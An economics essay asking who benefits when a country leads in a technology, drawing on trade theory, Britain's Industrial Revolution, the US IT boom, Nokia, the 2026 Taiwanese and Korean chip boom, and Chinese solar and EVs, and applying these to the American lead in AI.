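This is a good argument for selling technology abroad, but it assumes that ideas spread much more slowly than AI does. At half a percent a year, an idea takes 200 years on average to spread. Eaton and Kortum also consider instant diffusion with costless trade. In that case, wages are equal in the two countries unless the leader is so small that all of its workers do research. The inventing country still receives royalties, but they pay for researchers who could have earned the same wage making goods.

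### Which assumptions fit AI services?

AI companies are paid for only some of the technology that spreads abroad. A foreign firm that subscribes to a closed American model pays for the idea, much as in Eaton and Kortum's model. A Chinese laboratory that trains its own model on the American one's outputs, or matches it independently, is closer to the follower in Krugman's. Trade models usually track only how long a follower takes to learn to produce something. With AI, foreign customers can use the leader's model before a rival builds its own, so that delay matters more for the leader's profits than for anyone's access.

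The elasticity in the two-country example also depends on which products are being compared. AI as a whole may be a poor substitute for clothing or coffee, and that alone would make its price fall steeply as supply grows. But an American model is a close substitute for a slightly older Chinese one, so an American company could not easily keep its export price high the way Arden's monopoly did.

Arden exported half of everything it made, and no real country depends on AI exports to that extent. If AI exports brought in 1% of a country's income and their price halved relative to imports, with no increase in the quantity sold, the country would lose about 0.5% of its income. Samuelson's 20% loss occurs only if a rival takes over a third of what people buy. AI could still have larger effects through other industries. Grossman and Helpman show that when a country becomes better at making things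 it imports, it produces more and also pays less for what it still imports. If robots made clothing cheaply in the United States, its terms of trade would improve at the expense of the countries that now supply it, even if the robots ran on a Chinese model.

Samuelson also sets aside international investment, so his model has no foreign shareholders to take part of the gain.

Krugman's 1979 model fits AI worst in its assumption that labour is the only input. In the model, foreign demand for the leading country's new goods raises demand for its workers, and since any worker can make any good, everyone's wages rise together. An AI company that gains a million customers abroad mainly needs more chips and electricity. It may compete fiercely for a few thousand engineers, but that does little to raise a bus driver's pay. Samuelson saw the same weakness in his own model, and called its treatment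 of all workers in a country as identical his most important omission.

But he did give a reason why a lead once helped people outside advanced industry. American workers had "kind of a de facto monopoly access" to the country's capital and know-how, he wrote, which helps explain why even janitors earned more there than elsewhere. Firms that used the best methods could pay more, and other employers had to raise wages to compete for workers. That advantage faded after 1945 as the know-how spread abroad. AI sold over the internet spreads much faster. A hotel in Toronto can subscribe to an American model on the same day as a hotel in Cleveland, so the American lead gives the Cleveland hotel no particular reason to pay its cleaners more.

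## Who gained from Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution?

Historians have good records of what happened to Britain's prices, wages and trade during its decades-long lead in the Industrial Revolution. The lead was clearest in cotton. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a machine for spinning cotton thread, and James Watt patented an improved steam engine. India was then the world's main producer of cotton cloth, and Britain imported more cotton cloth than it exported. By the early nineteenth century Britain dominated the world market and was selling cloth to India. It was still dominant in the 1850s, although American mills were also using power looms by the end of the century. Britain's lead lasted at least two generations, compared with three to eight months for the American lead in AI.

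### Where the gains from cheap cloth went

British cotton firms competed hard with one another, so when their costs fell, their prices did too. *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* (Harley, 2019) reports that the relative price of a standard piece of calico fell to about a fifth of its early 1780s level by the late 1820s. Foreign customers paid the lower price as well, and by the 1850s they were buying about 60% of the industry's output.

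Britain's terms of trade fell as a result. Albert Imlah's index (1880 = 100) dropped from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840, so the same quantity of exports bought 44% fewer imports. But each yard of cloth also took much less labour to make, so Britain did not become 44% poorer. Between 1815 and 1840, the price of cotton textiles halved relative to imported goods, but the volume of cotton exports grew more than fivefold. Cotton exports therefore paid for more than two and a half times as many imports, though some of those imports were raw cotton for the mills.

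Harley argues that supplying the world with cloth did very little for British consumers. Suppose a length of cloth that once took five days' work now takes one. A British family can buy it for the price of a day's work, whether or not the mills also export. If the mills hire more workers to supply foreigners, those workers earn roughly what they could have earned in other jobs, and competition keeps the owners' profits down. So almost all the benefit of replacing expensive foreign cloth with cheap British cloth goes to the foreigners who wear it. Because Britain already exported textiles before the inventions, the fall in their price could in theory have led to immiserizing growth, in which a country produces more but ends up worse off. Harley raises this possibility but doesn't claim that it happened.

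The argument depends on cotton firms earning ordinary profits, and the evidence suggests they did. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) cites business records that imply returns of 9 to 13% on capital in the cotton industry in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, close to Allen's estimates for the whole economy.

Britain could have kept more of the gain by exporting less and charging more, as Arden's monopoly did. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey has suggested that the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846, had this effect by accident, because a country that buys less abroad also sells less abroad. Harley doubts that the effect was large. The Corn Laws probably held back mainly exports in which Britain had many competitors and so could not raise the price by selling less.

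### What Britain would have lost without trade

*Made in America?* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2008) agrees that foreign buyers received "a substantial share" of Britain's productivity gain through cheaper manufactures, but concludes that trade was vital to Britain. Income per person rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s, and the paper calculates that it would have risen by only 5% without trade.

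Clark and colleagues reached this figure with a model of the world economy in the 1760s and the 1850s. The model divides the world into Britain, North America with the Caribbean, and everywhere else. Each region uses land, labour and capital to produce some or all of eight types of goods, including cotton textiles, coal and food. To estimate what trade was worth to Britain, they cut the land, labour and capital of the other two regions to a twentieth of their real size, which left Britain with almost nobody to trade with. They then recalculated British prices and incomes.

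Losing trade would have cut Britain's income by less than 4% in the 1760s, but by over 27% in the 1850s. If income per person was 100 in the 1760s and 145 in the 1850s, the later loss would have reduced it to about 105, only 5% above its 1760s level. Workers would have lost more than the average, with real wages falling by a third. Landowners would have gained, because Britain would have had to grow its own food, making land more valuable.

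This conflicts less with Harley's argument than it seems to, because the two address different questions. Harley asks what Britain gained by making cloth for people who would otherwise have made their own, while Clark and colleagues ask what would have happened if Britain could hardly buy or sell anything abroad. *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014) separates the causes of that dependence. Starting from the 1760s economy, faster progress in cotton than in other industries raises the cost of losing trade from 3.3% to 9.4%. Growth in population and capital raises it to 18.3%. Britain depended on trade mainly because it had more people than its land could comfortably feed.

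The size of the loss is also uncertain. Harley earlier estimated that self-sufficiency in 1860 would have cost only about 6% of national income. When Clark and colleagues assumed that British goods could replace foreign ones much more easily, their estimate of the loss usually stayed at 15% or more, though it fell to 6.7% in one case that they dismiss as unrealistic.

None of these experiments measures the gain from leading. They compare a Britain that trades with one that doesn't, but Britain could also have traded if it had learned cotton spinning from France ten years later. The model also takes the inventions as given, so it can't show whether foreign demand encouraged people to invent. Clark and colleagues come a little closer in one of the 2014 experiments, where they spread the same total progress evenly over every industry instead of concentrating it in cotton and a few others. British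 living standards rose by about 50% either way, so Britain seems to have gained nothing extra from having its progress concentrated in a world-leading export industry.

The most direct test is to compare wages in Britain with those in neighbouring countries. If Britain's lead had made its workers richer, their wages should have pulled ahead. *What made Britannia great?* (Clark, 2006) compares real wages in northern England, southern England, the Netherlands and Ireland. Clark concludes that most of the new technology benefited Britain's competitors as much as Britain, which had become rich before the Industrial Revolution. Real wages leave out profits, but they are the right measure for people who lived on wages.

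### When British workers gained

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused British industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks this was largely true of the preceding decades, which he named "Engels' pause". Allen estimates that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%.

Allen attributes the lag of wages behind output to a shortage of capital. The new industries needed machines, their workers needed houses and towns, and employers could not easily use extra labour instead. Capital therefore earned high returns, and profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%. Workers had almost nothing to save, but capitalists saved some of their profits, and by the middle of the nineteenth century those savings had paid for enough factories, housing and railways to end the shortage. Wages then began to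 rise with output.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer estimates of output and prices and found a much smaller gap. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 38% and the amount that wages could buy, measured by dividing money wages by the cost of living, rose by 21%. Crafts also divided money wages by the average price of everything Britain produced, to show how much of their output workers were getting. The table gives both wage measures, with 1770 set at 100.

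| Year | Output per worker | Wages in terms of what Britain produced | Wages in terms of what workers bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 104 | 109 |
| 1830 | 125 | 124 | 114 |
| 1840 | 144 | 140 | 127 |
| 1850 | 154 | 165 | 149 |
| 1860 | 164 | 167 | 155 |

The two measures can diverge in a country that exports the goods it leads in making. Suppose a mill worker makes 10 yards of cloth a day, receives the value of 6 yards in wages and spends it all on bread. New machines raise output to 20 yards, and the wage, measured in cloth, doubles to 12 yards, which is still 60% of output. But if the price of cloth halves relative to bread, the worker can buy only as much bread as before. The gain has gone to people who buy cloth or sell bread, many of them abroad, rather than to the mill owner.

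Between 1800 and 1830, the prices of Britain's exports fell relative to those of its imports. Wages rose by 0.59% a year relative to the prices of what Britain produced, but by only 0.15% a year relative to the prices of what workers bought. Only part of this difference went to foreigners, because British rents and the Corn Laws also affected the cost of living.

Calculating labour's share of national income requires comparing output with the first measure of wages, not the second. Crafts finds that labour's share was 61% in 1770, 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Profits grew from 17% of national income to 31%, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

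Allen had anticipated part of this objection by reporting that labour's share also fell when measured in the prices of the time, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But Allen's later estimates, which Crafts cites, put the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. So Crafts seems to be right that capitalists did not take a growing share of national income from workers. Even so, workers' wages bought only 14% more in 1830 than 60 years earlier.

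Population growth may explain much of why British wages rose so slowly. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) argues that wages stagnated because the number of workers grew so fast, not because capital took the gains. Crafts estimates that if population growth had affected wages as it did in earlier times, real wages would have fallen by about 25% by 1820, but they rose by 12%. New technology may therefore have done much more for workers than the slow rise in their wages suggests. But that is the benefit of having the technology, not of having it first, and Clark's comparison suggests that people in other countries benefited about as much.

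Wages began to keep pace with output in the 1830s or 1840s. According to Allen, output per worker rose by 90% between 1840 and 1900, and real wages rose by 123%. Someone who started work at ten in 1790 was 60 in 1840.

Some workers lost heavily. Mechanical spinning at first helped handloom weavers by giving them plenty of cheap thread. Crafts reports that their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, and that their numbers reached 240,000 in 1820. Then power looms replaced them. By 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 were left. Many women had already lost their income from spinning by hand, and Harley thinks this loss may have more than cancelled out the rise in men's wages in the industrial north.

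### Rivals, followers and the Great Divergence

Indian textile producers lost export markets and then had to compete with British cloth at home. In the 1760s England bought about £700,000 worth of cotton textiles a year from regions outside the Americas and sold them only £45,000 worth. By the 1850s Britain bought practically none from them and sold them £34 million worth a year. Harley's description of textile production elsewhere as "effectively abandoned" except where it had protection seems too strong. Clark and colleagues assume that the cotton industry outside Britain and North America was still nearly five times as large as England's in the 1850s, and they suspect from a Victorian account of Indian cloth consumption that even this is too low.

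Many spinners and weavers abroad lost their livelihoods, while their neighbours could buy cheaper clothes. The handloom weavers of Lancashire suffered in much the same way, even though they lived in the leading country.

The period also saw the start of the Great Divergence between industrialising countries and the rest. One well-known explanation, from the historian Kenneth Pomeranz, is that Britain had coal and access to the raw materials of the Americas, while China lacked that access. Clark and colleagues tested the importance of the Americas. In their model, losing trade with North America and the Caribbean in the 1850s would have reduced Britain's income by only about 2%, because countries such as India, Egypt and Brazil could have supplied most of the cotton.

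The Great Divergence seems to have separated countries that adopted the new methods from those that didn't, more than it separated Britain from everyone else. Allen notes that by the late nineteenth century, weavers used power looms in Britain and America but handlooms in poorer countries. He has also argued that high British wages gave employers a reason to replace workers with machines and coal. By the same reasoning, a machine that paid for itself in Manchester might not have done so where labour was cheap. The White House's economists used the Great Divergence to suggest how much is at stake in AI, but it is better evidence for the benefits of adopting a technology than for the benefits of inventing it first.

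### How well the comparison with AI holds

Britain's experience suggests that a country can dominate a technology while much of the benefit goes to foreigners. Like Britain's cotton mills, American AI companies compete with one another, and their foreign customers benefit when prices fall. But there were hundreds of mills and only a few companies make frontier AI, so these companies may be able to keep prices further above their costs than the mill owners could.

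In other ways, Britain's lead was better suited to helping ordinary people at home than the US lead in AI is. The textile industry employed 11% of all workers in England and Wales in 1851, so its growth created many jobs, whereas AI companies employ very few people. But a fall in the price of AI would harm the United States less than the fall in the price of cloth harmed Britain, because AI is a much smaller share of US exports than cloth was of Britain's.

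AI is also spreading much faster than steam did. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its largest contribution, 0.41 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after Watt's patent. He warns against using the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for a sudden labour-saving shock, because overall productivity grew slowly. If AI raises productivity quickly, workers may not have to wait 70 years for a share of the gains, but those it displaces will have less time to find other work.

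The eventual rise in British wages does not guarantee that AI will also raise wages. In Allen's account, wages recovered because machines needed workers, so each new mill or railway increased demand for labour. An AI system that can do a whole job without a person may not increase that demand, even if its owners build many more data centres.

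## What did later technology leads do for people in the leading countries?

Britain led in cotton for generations, but British wage earners seem to have gained little more from the new machines than workers in neighbouring countries did. Later leads were shorter, and we have better statistics on them. The United States led in information technology (IT) in the 1990s, and Finland in mobile phones around 2000. Today Taiwan and South Korea lead in the chips that AI runs on, and China in solar panels and electric cars. In each case we can compare the industry's success with changes in typical incomes, and ask whether people gained because their country made the technology or because they used it.

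### The United States after 1995

By the 1990s, American companies such as Microsoft and Intel dominated the world market for software and processors. Output per hour in American businesses grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year until 2004. Growth then slowed again, although American companies still led the industry.

Typical incomes rose only in the first half of the surge. After inflation, median household income grew by about a tenth between 1995 and 2000, according to Census Bureau figures, as unemployment fell to 4%. Between 2000 and 2004, median income fell by about 4%, while output per hour rose by more than 10%. Incomes also rose quickly in some countries that imported most of the technology. In Britain, median household income grew by nearly 3% a year in the late 1990s, compared with about 2% in the United States. Many other things affect incomes, but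 these figures show no obvious benefit to households from living in the country that made the computers.

Using computers also raised American productivity more than making them did. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that IT explained about two thirds of the rise in productivity growth in the late 1990s. More of this came from businesses' investment in computers and software than from efficiency gains in the factories that made computers and chips. Shops and wholesalers had some of the largest productivity gains.

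European companies could buy the same computers, but Europe had no such surge. Perhaps computers were more productive in the United States because it had a large market, lighter regulation or the people who designed them close by. Or perhaps American companies were better at using computers, in which case their operations in other countries should have benefited too.

*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) separated these explanations by studying American companies' workplaces in Europe. American multinationals there got more out of their IT than other multinationals did, especially in the industries behind the surge at home. If the American advantage came from location, the two groups should have got equally good results, because an American-owned warehouse in Leeds and a German-owned one nearby operate under the same laws, hire from the same town and can buy the same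 computers. The study compared American companies with other multinationals because companies that expand abroad tend to be more productive than those that don't, whatever their nationality.

American companies might still have picked the best sites. In an earlier version of the study, from 2007, Bloom and colleagues checked for this by also looking at British workplaces that changed hands. Suppose two similar warehouses have computers that each add £100,000 a year to output, and an American company buys one warehouse while a Dutch company buys the other. If the computers then add £130,000 a year in the American-owned warehouse but still £100,000 in the Dutch-owned one, location can't explain the difference. Bloom and colleagues found that workplaces became better at using IT after an American takeover, but they found no such improvement at similar workplaces bought by other multinationals.

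Drawing on a survey of management practices, Bloom and colleagues attribute most of the American advantage to "tougher 'people management' practices", which cover how companies hire, promote, reward and dismiss staff. A company can adopt these practices wherever its computers come from, though some employees would not welcome them.

The design separates using a technology well from being in the country that invented it, but it can't rule out that inventing it helped indirectly. American managers may have learned to reorganise their companies around computers because they had computers early. Even if so, some of the benefit went abroad. The extra output of an American-owned warehouse in Leeds counts towards British GDP and can pay British wages, while the profit goes to the American owner.

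### Finland and Nokia

Finland's lead depended on a single company. Nokia became the world's largest maker of mobile phones in 1998 and remained so until 2012. It contributed a quarter of Finnish growth between 1998 and 2007, according to the economic research institute ETLA (2012). In 2000, when the economy grew by nearly 6%, Nokia was expected to contribute about a quarter of that growth and made well over 20% of the country's exports, according to The Irish Times' *Finns riding on the shoulders of giant offspring*. By that estimate, the rest of the economy contributed about 4.5 percentage points of growth. Without Nokia, Finland would have lost less growth than the company contributed, because Nokia's engineers would have done other work.

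Few Finns worked for Nokia, which provided nearly 1% of the country's jobs in 2008, according to ETLA figures in MacSurfer's *How Nokia's Lumia hopes carry the weight of a nation*. Other people benefited mainly through taxes. Nokia's share of all Finnish corporate tax peaked at 23%, according to HedgeNordic's *Nokia* (2016). Its employees also paid local taxes, and The Irish Times reported that in the village of Särkisalo, the local tax from one Nokia employee was enough to pay for a water purification plant and land for new housing.

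Most of the people who benefited from using Nokia's phones lived abroad, where they could buy the same handsets as Finns. Foreign sales grew from 70% of Nokia's total in 1990 to more than 98% in 2000, according to *The Role of Nokia in the Finnish Economy*. By 2000, foreigners also owned most of Nokia's shares.

Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and Nokia's phone business collapsed within a few years. Finnish customers bought iPhones and Samsungs instead, so they lost nothing as users. The losses fell on Nokia's staff and suppliers, and on the public budgets that relied on its taxes. In 2008, Nokia still accounted for 37% of Finland's spending on research and development, but its share of the country's corporate tax had already dropped to 9%.

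*Finland*, an essay on the risks of relying on a few large firms, describes what followed. Finland's current account, roughly what the country earns from the rest of the world minus what it pays out, swung from a surplus of nearly 7% of GDP into deficit, and more than a decade of stagnation began. Nokia was only part of the reason, because its collapse coincided with the global financial crisis and a long decline in demand for paper, another major Finnish export. Typical Finnish incomes had grown steadily in Nokia's best years but hardly grew in the decade after 2008.

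### Taiwan and South Korea in the AI chip boom

Taiwan and South Korea make vital parts of AI systems but not the leading models. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, including those Nvidia designs, and South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix make most of the memory chips that work alongside them. These leads have lasted much longer than the American lead in AI models. TSMC overtook Intel in manufacturing technology around 2018, and South Korean companies have led in memory since the 1990s.

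The boom has sharply raised Taiwan's growth and export figures. In November 2026 the government forecast growth of 13.28% for the year, the fastest since 1978, and record goods exports of $938.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). South Korea's central bank expects more ordinary growth of 3.9% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *BOK revises up S. Korea's 2026 growth outlook to 3.9%* (2026).

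But South Korea's GDP figures leave out most of its gain. Real GDP uses fixed prices, so it doesn't rise when each chip sells for more. Real gross domestic income measures what that output can buy. Xinhua's *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3* (2026) reports that real GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4% higher than a year earlier, while real gross domestic income was 18.8% higher, the fastest rise in nearly 49 years. Most of the difference came from soaring chip prices, which improved South Korea's terms of trade, whereas falling cotton prices had worsened Britain's.

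Household incomes have not risen in the same way. In South Korea's official survey for the same quarter, the average household's income was 2.1% lower than a year earlier after inflation. This comparison makes the boom look worse for families than it was. Kim Hyun-dong (2026) explains in *GDP 3.4% 성장에도 가계 실질소득 2년반 만에 감소* that much of the fall came from the end of spending coupons worth 100,000 to 500,000 won, which the government had given everyone in the third quarter of 2025.

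Earnings from work are a better guide because they exclude the coupons. They rose by 3.6% before inflation. Even this may overstate the growth, since the autumn holiday of Chuseok fell in September in 2026 and in October the year before, which probably moved some holiday bonuses into the third quarter. Earnings fell by 9.2% in the bottom fifth of households but rose in every other fifth, including by 4.9% in the top fifth.

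Taiwan's pay figures are better. The median regular monthly pay of full-time workers who are Taiwanese nationals was NT$41,120 in the first nine months of 2026, up 3.36%, the largest rise since records began in 2020. These figures come from Newtalk's report on official statistics, *受僱員工前9月月薪成長2.93% 創26年同期次高* (2026). Average pay including bonuses and overtime, which regular pay leaves out, rose by 4.54%. The table compares these figures with economic growth, using Huang (2026), *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元*, for Taiwan.

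| Change from a year earlier | Taiwan, first nine months of 2026 | South Korea, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, after inflation | +14.36% | +3.4% |
| Earnings, before inflation | +3.36% (median regular pay, full-time nationals) | +3.6% (average household's earnings) |
| Inflation implied by the official figures | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Earnings, after inflation | +1.4% | +0.6% |

So the typical worker's regular pay in Taiwan has grown about a tenth as fast as the economy. People may also have gained from a booming stock market, since share ownership is common there. Huang reports that consumer spending rose by 5.5% in the third quarter and securities firms' revenue by 77%. But output in hotels and restaurants grew by only 1.5%, compared with 21% in manufacturing.

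The benefits are also uneven among employees. About 70% of Taiwan's workers earn less than the average regular wage, because high salaries pull the average up. That share is a record for the first nine months of a year, but Newtalk reports that it has fallen for two years in a row among full-time workers who are Taiwanese nationals. The legislator Li Kun-cheng complains that people in their forties, and workers in hospitality and health care, are losing purchasing power. In response, the head of the statistics agency promised to look into publishing how real pay has changed at each earnings level, according to SETN's *近68%受雇者薪水低於平均！李坤城揭中產薪資停滯 籲公布實質購買力* (2026).

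A boom in one industry can cost other households money. South Korea's central bank raised interest rates in July and August 2026, when growth was strong and inflation high, and again in November. The chip boom was only one reason for the higher rates. In the third quarter, households' interest payments were 11% higher than a year earlier. Lee (2026) reports in *Disposable income for households with regular workers in Q3 posts 1st drop* that households headed by regular employees earned 1.7% more before inflation but had 0.8% less left after tax, interest and similar payments. A family with a mortgage and no chip shares may well have lost from the boom so far.

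A stronger currency could spread the gains more widely by making imported food and fuel cheaper. But the Taiwan dollar fell by 2% between July and late October as foreigners sold Taiwanese shares, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan GDP Grows 14.36% as AI Demand Lifts Third-Quarter Output* (2026). The South Korean won seems to have risen sharply in the second half of the year. The Korea Times converted sums at about 1,560 won to the dollar in July (Nam, 2026, *Chipmakers face pressure to share 'excess profits' despite investment pledge*) and at about 1,320 in December. If the won stays at that level, imports should get cheaper.

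### The argument over South Korea's chip profits

The chipmakers' own staff have done very well. Samsung's bonuses reached about $400,000, eight or nine times the average South Korean household's annual income, and unions in other industries began to demand more too (South China Morning Post, 2026, *South Korean unions push for higher payouts after Samsung’s US$400,000 bonus*). In September, production workers at SK hynix voted to take half of their bonuses in cash and half in shares (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). But the two SK hynix unions have only about 16,000 members, and Nam doubts that such payments will become normal elsewhere (2026, *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*).

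Politicians have therefore looked for ways to share the money more widely. According to Jung (2026), in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*, President Lee Jae Myung called for a debate on using the chipmakers' excess gains to narrow the pay gap between large and small firms, while business and labour disagreed over how much say the state should have over company earnings. Nobody has settled what counts as excess. Chip profits rise and fall sharply, so a company may need what it earns in a good year to survive a bad one.

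The latest proposal, from ruling party leader Kim Min-seok, is a "K-Bonus", a cash payment to the whole population out of the extra tax revenue. A party colleague said they worry the "trickle-down effect is not working properly". The opposition calls it a bribe to voters that would add to inflation. Kim Bo-kyoung (2026) reported in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* that some analysts think the government could pay each person around 150,000 won from a fund for surplus chip taxes, though a budget expert says parliament would first have to approve a new budget. A family of three would receive 450,000 won, about 0.7% of the average household's annual income. The per-person payment would be near the bottom of the range that people received in coupons in 2025.

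Taiwan is further along. Its government expects cash payments to the public to support consumer spending in 2027, according to Cardu's *經濟成長率大幅上調 今年破13％明年6.51％* (2026).

### Chinese solar panels and electric cars

China dominates two large industries, solar panels and electric cars, but many of its companies in them earn little or nothing. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculated in 2022 that China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels, and estimates that China built about 70% of the world's electric cars in 2024. China has been the largest maker of solar panels for well over a decade. Its advantage comes mostly from scale and low costs, and less from inventions that nobody else can match.

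Despite China's large share of the market, its companies keep undercutting one another's prices, because dozens of them sell similar products and local governments often support struggling factories to avoid losing jobs and tax revenue. The price of solar panels fell by almost half in 2023. In 2024, Longi, one of the largest manufacturers, lost 8.6 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion. The car industry did somewhat better that year, with an average profit margin of about 4%, but many makers of electric cars lost money.

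Foreign buyers have gained a great deal from China's lead in solar panels. Pakistan, where power from the grid is expensive and unreliable, imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember. Families and farmers there put Chinese panels on their roofs and fields, though Pakistan does not lead in solar technology. Other governments have reduced their citizens' gains from Chinese technology to protect local manufacturers. In 2024 the United States put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, and the European Union added duties of up to 35.3%.

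The record is mixed for Chinese workers. The IEA credits China's investment in solar manufacturing with more than 300,000 jobs between 2011 and 2022. But Reuters found that five of the largest solar companies cut about 87,000 jobs in 2024, almost a third of their staff. Nationally, median income grew by about 5% that year, roughly in line with the economy. Solar and car manufacturers employ too small a share of China's workers for any effect they had to be visible in the national median.

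Chinese households gained more clearly as customers. In mid-2025 BYD's smallest electric car cost 55,800 yuan (about $7,800) in China after discounts, while a European version with more equipment cost roughly three times as much. The IEA found that two thirds of the battery-powered cars sold in China in 2024 were cheaper than similar petrol cars, even without subsidies. China's lead in electric cars did bring its own buyers lower prices than buyers abroad paid, because the price war was fiercest in China. The price war also removed the profits that a lead is expected to bring.

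Taxpayers helped to pay for those low prices. Scott Kennedy of CSIS estimated that the Chinese government spent about $231 billion supporting electric cars between 2009 and 2023. That is about $470 for each of China's roughly 490 million households, or $31 a year. Families that couldn't afford an electric car helped to subsidise families that bought one, who probably came out ahead because about half of the support was sales tax exemptions for buyers.

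### Why small countries are a poor guide to large ones

In all these industries, foreigners could buy the product at about the same time as people in the leading country, or soon after. Any extra income from making it went first to the companies' owners and staff, and other residents depended heavily on taxes for a share. Typical pay sometimes rose during a lead, as in the United States in the late 1990s and in Taiwan in 2026, but much less than you would expect from the leading industry's success.

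Finland and Taiwan show larger national effects than a big country should expect, because the gains from a successful company are spread over fewer households in a small country. If a company earned an extra $50 billion abroad and paid a fifth of it in tax at home, the government would collect $10 billion. That is almost $3,600 per household in Finland, which has about 2.8 million households, but about $76 per household in the United States, which has about 132 million.

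Exports also matter much more to a small economy. Official forecasts for 2026 imply that Taiwan's goods exports are worth about 86% of its GDP, although part of that value comes from imported components. American exports of goods and services are worth only about 11% of GDP. A doubling of the world chip price affects most of Taiwan's economy, while a similar rise in the price of American AI services would barely change what the average American can afford to import.

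Small countries also face a larger risk from depending on a handful of firms. *Finland* calls this "Nokia risk" and lists South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that face it. If demand for AI chips fell as suddenly as demand for Nokia's phones did, Taiwan could have a severe recession. The United States would also suffer if its AI companies failed, especially through the stock market, but it has many other industries to rely on.

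A larger home market, however, keeps more of the benefit to users in the leading country. Finns bought less than 2% of Nokia's phones, so almost everyone who benefited from using them lived elsewhere. American companies have far more customers at home, although those customers would also benefit from an imported product.

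## How quickly do foreigners get the same technology, and who uses it most?

People outside the leading country are at a disadvantage as users only while they wait for its technology. That wait used to last decades, but AI services are often available abroad immediately. AI use still varies widely between countries, and Americans are not among the heaviest users.

### How long new technologies used to take

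In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag has shortened from more than a century for steamships to around a decade for the internet. They concluded that differences in adoption explain at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

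Historical records rarely show when a technology arrived in a country, so researchers estimated the date from how its use grew. In a simplified version of their method, the number of telephones per thousand people rises by the same amount every year after telephones arrive. If a country goes from 50 to 100 in five years, it is adding 10 a year, so it had already had telephones for five years at the start of that period. A country that goes from 500 to 600 over the same five years is adding 20 a year, so it had already had them for 25. The second country therefore got telephones 20 years earlier and also adopted them twice as intensively.

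*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), by Comin and Martí Mestieri, tracks how soon countries got 25 technologies and how intensively they used them. New technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how intensively people use them has widened. In a 2013 version of the study, Comin and Mestieri calculated that these two trends explain 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. Much of the divergence came from late arrival in the nineteenth century and from less intensive use in the twentieth.

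Much of a country's productivity growth appears to come from research done abroad. Eaton and Kortum, in *International Technology Diffusion* (1999), used patents to trace ideas between the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. Inventors normally pay for a patent abroad only if they expect someone there to use the idea, so many American patents in Germany suggest that American ideas are spreading there. Using patents along with data on research and productivity, they estimated that foreign research contributed about 40% of productivity growth in the United States and more than 80% in Germany, France and Britain. Wolfgang Keller's 2004 survey puts the foreign share at 90% or more for most countries.

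Patents are an imperfect guide, because companies keep some ideas secret and take out some patents only to obstruct rivals. Even if these estimates are far off, most countries owe most of their progress to inventions from abroad. In Eaton and Kortum's model, all five countries grow equally fast in the long run, and the ones that adopt ideas sooner are richer.

### Which countries use AI most

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison of AI use, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with the newest figures, which are from Microsoft's next report as covered by the Emirati newspaper البيان in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).

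| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using AI | Second half of 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Canada | 35.0% | 37.3% | 38.5% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% |
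| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The United States ranked 24th in Microsoft's ranking of AI adoption in the second half of 2025. It rose to 21st in early 2026 and stayed there in the second quarter, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). China, the other country near the frontier, was not in Microsoft's top 25 for the first quarter.

Lower usage in rural areas does not fully explain the low American figure. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that usage averages 32.9% in metropolitan counties. If the whole country had matched that in the first quarter, the United States would have ranked only 19th, still well behind Canada.

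Microsoft estimates these figures from usage data from its own software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and internet access. The method could miss people who mainly use Chinese apps on their phones. It also counts someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe the same as a programmer who works with AI all day, so it measures how widely AI has spread, not how much each person uses it.

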